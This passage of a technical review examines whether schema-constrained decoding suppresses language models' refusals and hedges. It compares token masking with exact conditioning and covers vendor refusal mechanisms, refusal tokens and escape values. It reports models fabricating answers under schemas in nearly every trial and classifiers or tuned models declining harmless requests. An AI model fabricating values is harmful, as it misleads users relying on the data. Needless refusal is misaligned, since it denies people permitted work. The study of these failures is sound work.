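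None of these scores measures closeness to the exact conditional distribution. Even the two samplers in the table had a different target, since they also gave extra weight to outputs that matched the input. The training method has a different target by design. In the idealised account of tuning, training with reward r and penalty β gives valid outputs probabilities proportional to P(w) × exp(r(w) ÷ β). This equals exact conditioning only if every valid output earns the same reward. With the paper's β of 0.02, a reward advantage of 0.1 would multiply an output's odds by about 150. A run of 1,000 steps probably stops well short of that, but it still moves the model towards high-reward outputs and away from its original odds.

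In the named-entity task, the choice of reward changed how often the model wrongly left fields empty. The task's format has fields for people, organisations, places and other names, and an empty field is always valid. Before training on either reward, the one-billion-parameter model left empty 8.56% of the fields that should have contained a name. Training on the direct reward alone raised this to 23.71%, and training on the reverse reward alone lowered it to 2.12%. The model trained on the reverse reward wasn't more accurate overall, apparently because it also filled fields that should have stayed empty or filled them with the wrong names.

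## Do the corrections restore refusals and hedges?

No published experiment appears to compare how often the same tuned model declines the same prompts under masking and under a corrected sampler. The papers introducing the corrections report tests on programs, sentence structure, database queries, molecules, planning problems and small artificial languages, but no measurements of refusals, so the available evidence is indirect.

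### The nearest experiments

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) set out to estimate how much accuracy a correction could restore in general. They gave six open models the same prompts with and without a mask, on three reasoning benchmarks and in four output formats. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points compared with free text, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. The researchers didn't test a corrected sampler, but they argue that better sampling can't recover a loss that mostly comes from the prompt.

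This is only a rough guide to what a correction could do, because the unmasked scores include replies that break the format, which exact conditioning would exclude. The mask's effect also varies between models. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), asking for JSON had little effect on grade-school mathematics, but enforcing it lowered scores by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither study measured refusals. A mask that barely changes accuracy could still remove many refusals, because right and wrong answers usually fit a JSON field equally well, while a refusal may not fit at all.

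*ExtractBench* (2026) is more relevant to abstention. It repeated 210 document extractions using vendors' enforced modes, and suggests that accuracy can fall because a model that struggles with part of a schema can no longer respond as it could without enforcement, by skipping fields, writing null or reorganising its output. Of these responses, a correction could restore only null, and only where the schema allows it.

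A corrected sampler can't restore outputs that the constraint excludes, even when it excludes them by mistake. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested a TypeScript decoder that rejects some valid programs, such as those that refer to a function before defining it. ("Alignment" in the title means the fit between a constraint, a model and a programming language, not preference tuning.) Qwen2.5 32B solved 72.3% of the problems in one benchmark with this decoder and 82.3% without it.

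The tool-selection experiment by Lee, a different author, did measure abstention. Lee cites several corrections but doesn't test them. In an exploratory analysis, the amount of probability the mask removed at the first token had no clear relation to lost abstentions below about 0.48, but a strong one above that. Lee expects corrections to help mainly above this point.

The threshold could also come from Lee's decoder, which always took the top token. When forbidden tokens hold less than half of the probability, the top token is more likely to be permitted, and if it is, the mask does not change the choice at that step. A threshold near one half could therefore appear even if masking and exact conditioning agreed.

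Lee also found that the mask removes more probability when prompts use the chat format that deployed systems normally use. In the main tests, which used raw text, the mask removed a median of 27% to 71% of the first-token probability on English questions, depending on the model. With the chat format, the medians were 95% to almost 100%. Exact conditioning would then depend on outputs that may be too rare for tuning to have shaped reliably.

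### *PhantomFill* as an indirect test

Usman's results allow a rough comparison of masking with exact conditioning. The prompted runs used no mask, so keeping only the replies that fit the schema is rejection sampling, and these runs approximate exact conditioning. The enforced runs used masking. Five open models completed both kinds of run, and the table shows how often they fabricated a reaction.

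| Model | Escape values, prompted | Escape values, enforced | Required fields, prompted | Required fields, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When escape values were available, the models fabricated in 199 of 200 prompted trials and in all 200 enforced ones. A correction moves the masked distribution towards the exact one, but it would change almost nothing here because the models' own valid outputs already contain fabricated answers nearly every time. Each model had only 40 trials per condition, so the 95% confidence intervals allow non-fabricated replies in up to 9% of prompted trials, or 13% for Phi-4. A correction might recover at most a few refusals.

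The result is weak evidence about other models, because masking can only suppress refusals in a model that makes some. The comparison omits the two open models with the most room to change. Gemma 4 26B avoided fabrication in 40% of the prompted trials with escape values, but for hardware reasons Usman didn't run it under enforcement. Gemma 4 e4B avoided fabrication in 35% of free-text trials, but in only 8% of trials with escape values. Usman excluded it because its constrained decoder returned nothing in 35 of 40 trials. The decoder also returned nothing on control posts that the model could have answered, so the empty outputs came from a software fault, not refusals. The eight non-empty outputs all contained fabrications.

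Usman didn't run Claude Haiku 4.5 under enforcement. That test would also be informative, because the model's fabrication rate was 58% in the prompted trials with escape values, so a mask could raise or lower it.

The comparison also assumes that the prompted and enforced runs differed only in the mask. Usman describes the enforced condition as a rerun of the same task but doesn't report the temperature for either, and a different temperature would change both distributions. The scoring program checked the values in the parsed JSON, not the whole reply, so a reply could pass and still violate the enforced grammar, for instance by including an extra field. A reply can also count as a fabrication even if it uses an escape value in one field. Usman counts escape values by field only for the enforced runs, so the comparison could miss a difference in individual fields.

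### Which corrections take the request into account?

A correction should raise the refusal rate on requests where masking had lowered it and leave it unchanged on other requests. It can do this only if its estimates depend on the request.

The estimates in SHIM, the method by Özgü and colleagues, don't restore refusals or hedges. Its predictor never receives the prompt, so for a given parser state, lexer state and candidate token, SHIM multiplies the language model's probability by the same factor for every request.

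Suppose a form must open with "declined" or "answered", and half of the requests lack the evidence needed to answer. When evidence is missing, the model often starts an answer and then adds a caveat that the grammar forbids. The table's first column repeats the probabilities from the earlier example in which 82% of outputs under exact conditioning were refusals.

| | Evidence missing | Evidence present |
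|---|---|---|
| Probability of "declined" | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Probability of "answered" | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Future validity after "declined" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Future validity after "answered" | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Refusals under masking | 60% | 2.4% |
| Refusals with one shared correction | 63% | 2.8% |
| Refusals under exact conditioning | 82% | 2.4% |

A predictor trained on equal numbers of both kinds of request sees four times as many answers to requests with evidence as to requests without it. It estimates the future validity after "answered" as

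(0.20 × 0.3 + 0.80 × 0.9) ÷ (0.20 + 0.80) = 0.78

The true values are 0.3 and 0.9. On requests without evidence, the shared correction recovers only about 3 of the 22 points that masking lost. It also makes refusals slightly too common on requests with evidence, where masking was already exact. Training a separate predictor for each request would avoid the averaging but would need about a thousand free completions per request.

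Models that refuse in prose cause a further problem for SHIM, because its training examples come from free completions. Suppose 98% of a model's replies are prose refusals and a tenth of the rest use the escape value. A thousand completions then contain about twenty JSON replies, two of which use it. The predictor learns from the prose refusals that prose is invalid, which the mask already enforces, but it learns nothing from them about whether to decline or answer inside the form.

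The one-step lookahead that Nie and colleagues tested depends on the request, but it covers only the token after the candidate. With recomputed probabilities, it can detect a caveat that starts right after "yes", but not one that starts several fields later.

*GrammarRL* also uses the request, but its reverse reward may discourage refusals. This reward depends on how well the input can be reconstructed from the output, and a value such as "insufficient_evidence" carries almost no information about the input. The reward would therefore usually favour a completed field, even one with a guess in it. The direct reward could offset this if the original model gave the escape value a much higher probability. Nobody has tested the method on forms where declining is correct.

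Samplers that score whole outputs with the language model avoid SHIM's averaging problem because those scores depend on the full prompt. In the example, plain rejection and CARS, which Parys and colleagues prove exact, would produce refusals in 82% of outputs when evidence is missing and 2.4% when it is present. The Metropolis-Hastings sampler and sequential Monte Carlo would approach those rates. These methods are the most likely to restore refusals that masking suppressed, if any correction can, but none of them can restore refusals written in prose.

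### An experiment that would settle the question

With a small enough schema, researchers could compute both the token-masked and the exactly conditioned distributions without sampling. For example, a form could have a decision field with the values "approve", "deny" and "insufficient_evidence", followed by a reason code with eight possible values, which makes 24 possible objects. Allowing each object with or without the usual spaces gives 48 strings and keeps the grammar from excluding a model's normal way of writing JSON.

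Let a(w) again be the product of the allowed masses along string w. One pass of the model over each string gives both P(w) and a(w), and the two escape rates follow:

exact escape rate = (sum of P(w) over strings that decline) ÷ (sum of P(w) over all 48 strings)

masked escape rate = sum of P(w) ÷ a(w) over strings that decline

To check the code, the researchers can sum each string's masked probability over its permitted token splits and confirm that the totals for all 48 strings add up to 1. With two models and 200 requests, each in one version with the necessary evidence and one without, they would have to score 38,400 strings, which is a small job for a single GPU.

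The two models should be the base and tuned versions of the same system, run with identical prompts at a temperature of 1. The tuned version should sometimes decline in valid JSON, as Gemma 4 26B did for Usman. The researchers should also run it in its normal chat format, collect replies to the same prompts without the grammar constraint, and count how many decline in any form. This would separate refusals that the grammar excludes from refusals that masking makes too rare.

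The comparison with the base model shows whether masking hides an effect of tuning. Let D be the exact odds of declining divided by the masked odds. Taking logarithms and subtracting the base model's values from the tuned model's gives

change in log exact odds = change in log masked odds + (log D_tuned − log D_base)

Masking therefore understates how much tuning raised the odds of declining only if tuning also raised D. Suppose the base model has masked odds of declining of 0.1 and a D of 1, and the tuned model has masked odds of 1.5 and a D of 3. Tuning then multiplied the odds by 45 under exact conditioning but by only 15 under masking.

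The results on requests without evidence could take several forms, and more than one may apply.

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The tuned model declines equally often under both methods | Masking doesn't suppress its refusals, so any loss comes from the prompt or the grammar |
| It declines more often under exact conditioning, and the base model doesn't | Masking suppresses part of what tuning taught, and an accurate correction would restore it |
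| Both models decline more often under exact conditioning, with the same D | A correction would add refusals, but masking had already preserved the change that tuning made to the odds |
| The tuned model declines less often under exact conditioning | A correction would make refusals rarer |
| Under exact conditioning, both models decline equally often | Tuning left the overall odds of declining within the form unchanged, so there is no tuning effect on them to restore |

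Results on requests with evidence are a necessary control. If the exact escape rate is higher on those requests too, a correction would make the model decline questions it could answer.

The last outcome in the table is plausible. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a method for preserving refusals at high temperatures, relies on an earlier finding that safety tuning mainly shapes the first few tokens of a reply. In a JSON reply, the grammar largely determines those tokens. If tuning has little effect on later tokens, the tuned model may choose between "approve" and "insufficient_evidence" much as the base model does. But the finding is about refusals of unsafe requests and may not hold for replies that report missing evidence.

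The same prompts could then test the corrections, since the exact rate for every request would be known. Training SHIM on a mix of requests with and without evidence would show how much the averaging matters in practice.

Hedges in free text need a different test, because nobody can list every valid wording. Researchers could draw replies with masking and with CARS, and have raters judge whether each reply hedges without knowing which method produced it. The text field should have a length limit, because the two methods are most likely to differ under one. Detecting a change from 50% to 45% in the share of replies that hedge would take about 1,600 replies per method.

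Outsiders could run a simpler version of this test on hosted models, without access to token probabilities. They would describe the schema in a prompt, sample replies with and without enforcement, and compare the enforced replies with the valid unenforced ones. If exact conditioning used escape values in 40% of replies and masking in 20%, about 80 valid replies per condition would usually be enough to detect the gap.

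Some vendors of hosted services add instructions to the prompt when enforcement is on, so both conditions would need the same added text. Enforcement may also be incomplete. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that the share of GPT-5.4's replies that passed the JSON check fell from 87% to 81% with schema enforcement on, although a working mask should have raised it.

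## How can a system keep refusal available under a schema?

A developer who wants prose refusals back has to change the constraint. The large vendors let some refusals bypass the schema. Other designs apply the mask later in the reply, train the model to label its refusals, or put escape values in the schema.

### Refusals that bypass the schema

When OpenAI launched Structured Outputs in 2024, it promised that models could still refuse unsafe requests. The refusal appears in a separate field called "refusal", which software can check before it tries to parse the structured output. In the launch announcement's example, the field reads "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request."

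OpenAI doesn't explain how that sentence gets past the mask, which should reject it at the first token. The engine might always permit a special token that begins a refusal, or a separate safety system might check the request and supply the reply. The sample response lists 11 output tokens, about the length of the sentence, which suggests that a model wrote it. But OpenAI's current guide attributes refusals to the model in one place and to "the OpenAI safety system" in another. Masking could give refusals the wrong probability if the model chooses between a special token and the opening brace, but it has no effect on them if a separate system decides.

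Anthropic states that a safety refusal takes precedence over the schema. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the API reports a refusal as the reason for stopping when a safety classifier intervenes, but a refusal written by the model itself arrives as ordinary text. Since the grammar constrains ordinary text, it is unclear whether the model's own refusals can bypass a schema.

Google offers filters that block content. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the adjustable ones are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models and "don't directly influence the model's behavior". Google's lists of best practices and limitations for structured outputs don't mention refusals by the model.

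| Service | Trigger | What the software receives |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A refusal for safety reasons | The refusal text in its own field |
| Anthropic | A refusal for safety reasons | A successful response marked "refusal", with content that may be empty, partial or outside the schema |
| Google's Gemini API | A filter blocks the input or the response | An error with a code such as "safety", and no content |
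| Gemini on Google Cloud | A filter blocks the response | A finish reason such as "SAFETY", and no content |

### Broken pipelines and unneeded refusals

A refusal outside the schema breaks software that expects every response to match the schema. Anthropic's API returns classifier refusals as successful responses, even in batch jobs, so a developer who monitors only errors will miss them. The Gemini API returns an error instead, as Google's *Safety settings* explains, but software that retries every error will resend the blocked request.

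Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that the classifiers can also decline harmless work in cybersecurity, the life sciences and machine learning. Developers can keep the pipeline running by having the API retry a refused request on another Claude model, but some records then come from a model that may decline or guess at different rates.

The schema can also cause a refusal. Anthropic warns that a JSON field for reasoning may trigger the classifier that protects the model's internal reasoning, and suggests asking for a short explanation instead. In 2024, OpenAI recommended a separate reasoning field to improve answers. A schema with such a field could therefore work on one service and lead to refusals on another.

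### Delaying the mask

A delayed constraint leaves the start of the reply unmasked and applies the grammar only after a trigger. Whether this preserves refusals depends on the trigger.

One possible trigger is the end of the model's reasoning. Anthropic's grammars don't apply to the model's thinking, so the model can assess the evidence before it starts the form. Setiawan's grammar prevented this by requiring the decision first. The mask still covers the final answer from its first token, so if the schema has no escape value, a model that has concluded it should decline must fill in the form anyway.

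Suppose that in 80% of runs the model concludes in its reasoning that evidence is missing, after which it would write a valid form only 10% of the time without constraints. In the other 20% of runs, it would write one 90% of the time. With a mask that starts after the reasoning, 80% of the completed forms contradict the reasoning. Exact conditioning over the whole reply lowers this share to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18) = 31% because it makes reasoning that leads to a refusal less likely, but neither method returns a refusal.

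The other common trigger is the start of a structured block, such as an opening brace or the marker for a tool call. This trigger does preserve refusals, because the model can decline in prose without producing it. Developers can get a similar effect by enforcing a schema only on tool inputs and leaving the model free to reply in text.

Suppose a model refuses in prose with probability 0.95 and starts a JSON object with probability 0.05. Without a mask, 60% of those objects would be valid.

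| Method | Refusals | Valid JSON | Invalid JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| Mask from the first token | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Exact conditioning on valid JSON | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Mask once JSON begins | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Exact conditioning on a refusal or valid JSON | 97% | 3% | 0% |

The last row comes from 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.03). Allowing prose refusals raises the refusal rate by 95 points, and replacing the delayed mask with exact conditioning adds only two more. The two methods differ only because the delayed mask turns the 2% of outputs that would be invalid JSON into valid forms.

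The gap between token masking and exact conditioning can be larger. If the unconstrained model refuses half the time and only a tenth of its JSON objects are valid, the refusal rate is 50% under token masking and 91% under exact conditioning.

Allowing refusals also makes exact sampling much more efficient. In the first example, the valid mass is 0.03 when the software accepts only JSON, so plain rejection sampling needs about 33 attempts on average. If the software also accepts refusals, the valid mass rises to 0.98 and the average falls to 1.02 attempts.

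The example assumes that every prose reply is a refusal. In practice, a model may also answer the question in prose, and the delayed mask allows that. The software then has to tell refusals from other text, which a grammar can't do because it has no rule for which sentences decline a request.

### Training a model to label its refusals

A label at the start of each reply would solve this problem. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on replies that began with a special "refuse" token if they declined and a "respond" token otherwise. The model therefore predicts the type of reply before it writes the text. Software can read the probability of the refuse token and insert the token when that probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more refusals without retraining.

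The main experiment used Llama 3 8B. The training data combined general conversations with about 10,000 refusals and about 1,000 contrast examples, which are answerable requests that resemble ones the model should decline. The test set had 1,000 requests the model should decline, for reasons including safety and missing information, and 379 it should answer. A larger model judged the replies and agreed with the researchers' labels on about 91% of a sample of 150.

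The table gives the F1 score, which is 1 when a model makes every needed refusal and no others. Unneeded refusals are the share of the 379 answerable requests that the model declined.

| Version | F1 | Unneeded refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal token | 0.918 | 18.2% |
| One refusal token | 0.940 | 13.3% |
| One refusal token, threshold 0.1 | 0.938 | 22.8% |
| Five tokens for different kinds of refusal | 0.935 | 11.6% |
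| Five tokens, threshold 0.1 for two of them | 0.946 | 11.9% |

Training with one token improved both measures even without a threshold. Setting a threshold of 0.1 on that token made the model decline more of the requests it should decline, but it also raised unneeded refusals from 13.3% to 22.8%. With separate tokens, the researchers could lower the threshold for only the two kinds of refusal the model most often missed. Refusals of questions with no definite answer rose from 85.6% to 93.6%, while unneeded refusals barely changed. However, the researchers chose these thresholds using the test questions, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

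The contrast examples mattered too. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to refuse only questions about recent or unclear dates. Without contrast examples, it also began refusing about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, up from almost none.

Jain and colleagues didn't combine the tokens with a grammar, but a grammar could permit either the refuse token followed by prose or the respond token followed by JSON. Software could then recognise a refusal from its first token.

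The label isn't fully reliable, though. In the test, 46 of the 323 replies that started with the respond token were refusals. Under the combined grammar, the mask would turn those refusals into completed forms.

A developer could set the threshold by comparing the costs of the two kinds of mistake. Let p be the probability that the model should decline. Refusing costs less on average when

p > cost of an unneeded refusal ÷ (cost of an unneeded refusal + cost of a wrong form)

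If a wrong form is nine times as bad as an unneeded refusal, the threshold is 0.1. This assumes that the refuse token's probability is a good estimate of p. In the study, the model's predicted refusal rate differed from the actual rate by an average of 27 percentage points, or 23 after a simple correction. Developers would therefore need to choose the threshold by testing it on their own requests. They would also need to fine-tune the model themselves, which hosted services may not allow.

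### Escape values for missing evidence

OpenAI and Anthropic document ways for a model to refuse for safety reasons, but these don't cover harmless requests that give the model too little evidence to fill in the schema. OpenAI warns that its models always try to follow the schema and may invent values when the input is unrelated to the schema. In *Instruct refusal when using Model response format*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked for a way to get a refusal when an image contains nothing to extract.

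OpenAI's guide suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty values or a fixed sentence in such cases. An empty value is ambiguous because it could mean, for example, that a document contains no date or that the model couldn't read it. A fixed sentence fits in a text field but not in a number field or an enum.

An escape value lets the model state the reason explicitly, although many of the models Usman tested rarely used one. The schema's author can add an escape value to each field or have the model decide once for the whole form.

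An escape value in each field, such as null, lets the model give the answers that the evidence supports and decline the rest. But a small error in the schema can make null unavailable. OpenAI's example of an optional temperature unit sets the field's type to string or null but lists only "F" and "C" as permitted values. Under the JSON Schema standard, a value must satisfy both rules, so null is invalid. OpenAI's engine may be more lenient, but developers can avoid the problem by adding null to the list.

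Anthropic limits each request to 16 fields with alternative types, such as text or null, because each one makes the grammar much slower to compile. A long form may therefore be unable to allow null in every field. An escape value in an enum, such as "insufficient_evidence", is ordinary text, so it shouldn't count towards the limit. Anthropic also doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of enum values, particularly after a space. If the escape value is "not enough evidence", the model might return "not Enough evidence", and software that looks for an exact match would miss it.

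For a single decision, the schema can accept either the completed form or a short object that gives a reason for declining. OpenAI doesn't allow such alternatives at the top level of a schema, but it does allow them inside a field. Google puts alternatives inside a field in a content moderation example, where the field holds either details of the spam or a summary of a legitimate message.

A reason field also reduces one cause of misweighting, because it makes a refusal with an explanation a valid output. Anthropic's service moves optional fields to the end, so the decision field must be required there if it should come before the content. But with a single decision for the whole form, one missing detail can force the model to either decline all of it or guess.

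The software that receives the form also has to handle the escape value correctly. If it replaces null with a default such as "approve", it turns a refusal into a decision.
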